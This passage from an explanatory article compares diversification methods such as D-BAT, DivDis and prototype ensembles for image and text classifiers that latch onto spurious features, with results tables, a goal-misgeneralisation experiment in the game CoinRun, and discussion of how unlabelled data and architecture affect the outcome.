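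The table gives both penalties for three possible second classifiers, assuming the first uses the background and every answer has a probability of 90 per cent. The "conflicts only" set contains equal numbers of cows on sand and camels on grass. The "balanced" set adds equal numbers of cows on grass and camels on sand.

| Second classifier | D-BAT, conflicts only | D-BAT, balanced | Mutual information, conflicts only | Mutual information, balanced |
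|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the background | 1.71 | 1.71 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Uses the animal | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Reverses the background | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

On the balanced set, mutual information is lowest for the animal classifier, which is the one we want, while D-BAT's loss is lowest for the reversed copy. On the set with only conflicts, the animal classifier always gives the opposite answer to the background classifier. Its D-BAT loss is therefore low, but its mutual information with the background classifier is as high as a copy's. Which method works better depends on what the unlabelled set contains.

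### Results on data with spurious features

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on images that join a handwritten digit to a second picture, and on two more natural image datasets. Waterbirds contains photographs of birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, which match the type of bird in 95 per cent of the training images. Camelyon17 contains images of tissue with and without tumours, and its test images come from a hospital that supplied no training images. The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of the better of two networks.

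| Data | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled data like the test data | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit joined to a coat or dress | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
| Digit joined to a car or truck | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |
| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 88.7 | not tested |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 88.8 |

The last column shows how much the choice of unlabelled data matters. For the cars and trucks, the other unlabelled images joined digits to frogs, cats and other things, but never to cars or trucks. They still made network 2 rely less on the digit, but the effect was much weaker. On a fifth collection, of photographs and drawings of office and household objects, D-BAT made no clear difference to the better network.

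These accuracies depend on labelled validation images from outside the training source, which the researchers used to pick the better network.

Lee and colleagues made Waterbirds harder by removing every training image in which the background didn't match the bird. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handles worst. DivDis with two heads reached 82.4 per cent, compared with 34.8 for two ordinary networks and 33.4 for two networks trained with Teney and colleagues' gradient penalty. Two networks are few for the gradient penalty, which Teney and colleagues used with at least eight.

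DivDis also did well on the collages of four pictures. With four heads, it scored 75.1 per cent on house numbers and 66.1 per cent on clothing, similar to 16 separate networks trained with the gradient penalty. When Lee and colleagues doubled the height and width of the collages, networks trained with the gradient penalty learned only the digits, while DivDis did about as well as before. The comparison is not quite even, because DivDis also used unlabelled collages in which the four pictures varied independently.

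On Camelyon17, DivDis scored 90.4 per cent, and the best of five other methods that use unlabelled data scored 86.7. D-BAT, which also used unlabelled images from the validation hospital, scored 88.8 per cent. The DivDis and D-BAT results are within each other's variation between runs.

DivDis was much weaker at recognising blond hair in the celebrity photographs, where gender was the spurious feature. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0 per cent. A method that retrains a network with extra weight on the examples it first got wrong reached 81.1 per cent when researchers tuned it using group labels, but 40.6 per cent when they tuned it on average accuracy.

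### How the mix of unlabelled data changes the result

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) systematically varied the unlabelled data in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They define the spurious ratio as the share of unlabelled inputs on which the spurious feature gives the right label. For the cows and camels, this ratio is 0 in the set with only conflicts, 0.5 in the balanced set, and close to 1 in a set that resembles the training data.

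They first studied linear classifiers on points in a square, where the horizontal position determines the true label and the first classifier uses the vertical position. They trained the classifiers one after another in both methods, so that only the penalties differed. At a ratio of 0, D-BAT's second classifier is exactly right, while the DivDis penalty gives a diagonal boundary that uses both positions equally.

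At a ratio of 0.5, the DivDis penalty leads to the right classifier, while D-BAT's loss leads to the reverse of the first classifier, as in the table for cows and camels. The reversed classifier would also get the labelled points wrong, so this result is for a case where the disagreement term outweighs the labels.

Small image networks trained on digits joined to photographs showed the same pattern. D-BAT was most accurate at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy was up to 30 points lower at other ratios. As the ratio approached 1, the accuracy of both methods fell to chance, because the features conflicted in hardly any of the unlabelled images. Changing the penalty strength or adding classifiers did not make up for an unsuitable ratio.

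When Pagliardini and colleagues took their unlabelled images from the same source as the test images, the set was balanced, so D-BAT might score higher than 73.3 per cent on cars and trucks with a better mix.

In practice, nobody can calculate the spurious ratio without knowing the spurious feature and the true labels. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio and combining the two penalties accordingly, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable ratio. Someone who could already tell which feature was spurious could estimate the ratio to within about 10 percentage points from a random sample of 100 labelled images.

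### Why disagreement is not enough

Even perfect disagreement doesn't guarantee that any of the classifiers is good. Suppose two unlabelled images both show cows, and three classifiers answer (camel, camel), (camel, cow) and (cow, camel). Any two of them agree on at most one image, and none is right on more than one.

Benoit and colleagues prove a general version for two classes. For n unlabelled inputs, there is a set of 2n − 1 classifiers in which any two agree on at most half of the inputs and none is right on more than half. With 1,000 unlabelled images, 1,999 classifiers could therefore each disagree with every other on at least 500 images, and all do no better than guessing.

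D-BAT and DivDis nevertheless often succeed with two classifiers, because training favours some ways of disagreeing over others. Benoit and colleagues found that the later classifiers also followed the network's own biases. The simplicity bias that leads the first classifier to the easiest feature seems to lead the second to another fairly easy one. This works well if that feature is the animal's shape, but badly if it is another spurious feature.

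If the features a network tends to learn matter this much, results should depend on its architecture and pretraining. Benoit and colleagues tried a range of pretrained networks on the harder version of Waterbirds and on the collection of office and household objects. The best network was often 10 to 20 points ahead of the second best, and no network was best on both.

ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to which network would work. A vision transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images had the highest ImageNet accuracy of the group, but was well behind the best network in every test. Another transformer, third on ImageNet, failed completely with DivDis.

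Adding more classifiers did not close these gaps. The table gives the best classifier's accuracy, in per cent, from each set on Waterbirds, using the second-best network in each setting.

| Number of classifiers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| DivDis | 49.4 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 48.4 |

D-BAT trains its networks in sequence and keeps the earlier ones, so the constant 57.1 means that none of the three extra networks beat the first two. DivDis trains all its heads together, so extra heads can make the others worse, and its accuracy fell when it had as many as 64.

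The unlabelled data and the architecture also affect each other. To show this, Benoit and colleagues divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and used the groups as the true labels. They found two spurious divisions of the images, one easier for a fully connected network and one easier for a ResNet-18. The training set contained only images on which both spurious divisions matched the true one.

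With D-BAT, the fully connected network reached 89.2 per cent accuracy and the ResNet-18 only 56.7 when the unlabelled images reversed the division that the fully connected network preferred. When the images instead reversed the ResNet-18's preferred division, the ResNet-18 reached 77.0 per cent and the fully connected network 55.4. The researchers built these data to produce the effect, so the experiment shows that it can happen but not how often.

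### Choosing with a few labels

Benoit and colleagues assume that someone can always identify the best classifier in the set. In practice, choosing it requires extra information, as it does with the gradient penalty.

Two classifiers can differ in accuracy only because of inputs on which they disagree. Lee and colleagues therefore rank the unlabelled images by how strongly the heads disagree, ask a person to label the top few, and keep the head that gets the most right. With two classes and two heads, exactly one head is right about each image on which they disagree. In the example, someone would label a photograph of a cow on sand.

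One label is enough if the good head never makes a mistake on such images. If it is right on 80 per cent of them, choosing by a single label gives the wrong head one time in five. With 15 labels and independent mistakes, the good head matches most of them more than 99 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels in most experiments, though one was enough for the joined digits and photographs.

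Labelling random images also works but takes more labels. If the heads disagree on 1 per cent of the images, people have to label about 100 on average to find one that separates the heads. However, they can label random images before training. On the harder version of Waterbirds, DivDis with four labels did better than two methods that trained on 128 labelled images from outside the training source.

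These labels help only if the set contains a good classifier. When Lee and colleagues used the same procedure to choose between two ordinary networks, worst-group accuracy rose only from 34.8 to 36.0 per cent.

A person can sometimes choose between heads without new labels by looking at their attribution maps. On one joined image from the training set, one head's map highlighted the half with the digit, and the other's highlighted the half with the photograph. Someone who knew that the photograph was the intended evidence could pick the right head from these maps. This method has the usual limits of attribution maps.

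### Leaving a disagreement open

When nobody can choose between the classifiers, a system could keep them all and pass an input to a person when they disagree. For a cow on sand, a classifier that relies on the animal might give "cow" 90 per cent, while one that relies on the background gives "camel" 90 per cent. Averaging them gives 50 per cent for each, which reveals the disagreement. If both classifiers relied on the background, both would give "camel" 90 per cent, and the system would accept the wrong answer.

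Pagliardini and colleagues tested whether D-BAT makes ensembles less confident on unfamiliar images. They trained four networks on five of the CIFAR-10 classes, used the other five classes as unlabelled data, and then showed the networks photographs from CIFAR-100. An ordinary ensemble often gave one class a probability above 90 per cent, even though none of the five was correct. For most images, the D-BAT ensemble's highest probability was below 70 per cent. Its accuracy on the five classes it had learned was 91.2 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for the ordinary ensemble.

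This is a promising basis for abstention, but the researchers didn't test a rule for when to abstain. Such a rule could also discard correct answers, because one classifier may be reliable even when another disagrees with it. In the balanced set of cows and camels, a system that abstained at every disagreement would pass half of the photographs to a person, although one of its two classifiers was right about all of them.

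### A game with two possible goals

The same ambiguity arises when researchers train a program to act. In the simple video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. The program controlling the character, called an agent, learns from a reward it gets only for reaching the coin. If the coin is always at the far right, "get the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same reward in every training level. Earlier experiments found that agents trained this way tend to ignore a coin placed elsewhere and run to the end of the level, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

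Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in the video game *CoinRun* on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. They also built an agent that could learn from new levels without receiving any reward there. It recorded images from the first 50 steps of 50 such levels, and an algorithm used these images to produce two reward functions that both fitted the original training. One corresponded to reaching the right side and the other to getting the coin.

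The researchers then tried two ways of using the pair. In one, a person chose between the reward functions after looking at an example image for each, a choice that takes one bit of information. In the other, nobody chose, and a "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two rewards.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
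| Prudent, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| Reward chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The standard agent barely beat a program that always moves right, so it mostly collected coins that happened to lie in its path. Averaging the two rewards gave half the improvement that the person's choice did. In the game, an agent can often satisfy both rewards by collecting the coin and then continuing right, but a classifier can't combine two conflicting labels, because one animal can't be both a cow and a camel.

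The experiment is hard to check because the algorithm is proprietary, and some of the researchers worked for the company that owns it. Unlike the standard agent, the agent with the chosen reward also trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with the coin in random places. It still failed to get the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, so the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", is an overstatement.

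Developers who control the training levels have a simpler remedy. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position during training only within the rightmost 20 per cent of the level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere. So a modest amount of rewarded experience in which the two goals conflict may remove the need to generate several explanations and choose between them.

### Many prototypes on a frozen network

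To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, avoid the choice between classifiers by averaging many small ones. They use labelled images that they held back from training, instead of unlabelled data. First they train a network in the ordinary way and freeze everything except its last layer, which they replace with prototypes. A prototype is a point in the space of the network's activations, and each small classifier has one for each class. The probability of class y for an input x is

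exp(−D(x, y)) / Σ over all classes k of exp(−D(x, k))

where D(x, y) is the distance between the activations for x and the prototype for class y, after scaling both to a standard length. The researchers train 15 such classifiers in turn, each on a different random selection of the held-back data. A penalty on the inner product between prototypes of the same class pushes them to point in different directions.

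The method raised worst-group accuracy on most of the nine datasets, including some text datasets. The table gives figures in per cent for four of the nine, using prototypes trained without group labels. The text classifiers used BERT.

| Dataset | Ordinary last layer | Average of 15 prototype classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 77.9 | 94.1 |
| Celebrities' hair colour | 66.5 | 84.6 |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 66.5 | 70.9 |
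| Toxic comments | 69.4 | 68.9 |

Much of the gain on images probably came from the held-back data rather than the variety of the prototypes. For Waterbirds, those data come from the validation set, which shows half of the birds on the wrong background and so contains many labelled conflicts. With a weaker version of the frozen network, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 69.1 per cent. An existing method that retrains the last layer on held-back data raised it to 89.0, and the prototypes raised it to 91.0. The prototypes added more on the celebrity photographs, where the three figures were 57.6, 73.7 and 81.9.

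To and colleagues also varied the number of prototypes per class on four datasets. Increasing it from one to 15 raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 3.7 per cent in relative terms, and increasing it to 40 brought no further gain. In a separate comparison, the prototypes stopped improving early when they all trained on the same selection of data. Training them on different selections helped, and adding the penalty worked best.

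The method still relies on some knowledge of the groups. To and colleagues say they tuned its settings on worst-group accuracy in the validation data, which requires group labels. The method can also only rebalance features the network already has, as is the case with very large dropout in fine-tuning. The gain on Waterbirds suggests that these included features of the birds themselves.
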